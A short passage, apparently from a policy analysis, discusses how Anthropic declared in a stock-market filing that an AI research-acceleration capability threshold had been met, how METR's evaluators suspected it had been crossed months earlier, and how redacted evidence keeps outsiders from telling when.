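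Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. If METR's suspicion is right, the warning came almost four months late. The delay apparently did no serious harm, but an early-warning threshold is useful only if the developer recognises promptly that it has been met.

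The case is evidence for using a capability trigger and for defining it more precisely than this one was. Propensity had no bearing on whether the models were speeding up research. The evaluators could challenge Anthropic's conclusion because they had seen private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't tell from the published reviews exactly when the threshold was crossed or which measurement should have triggered escalation.
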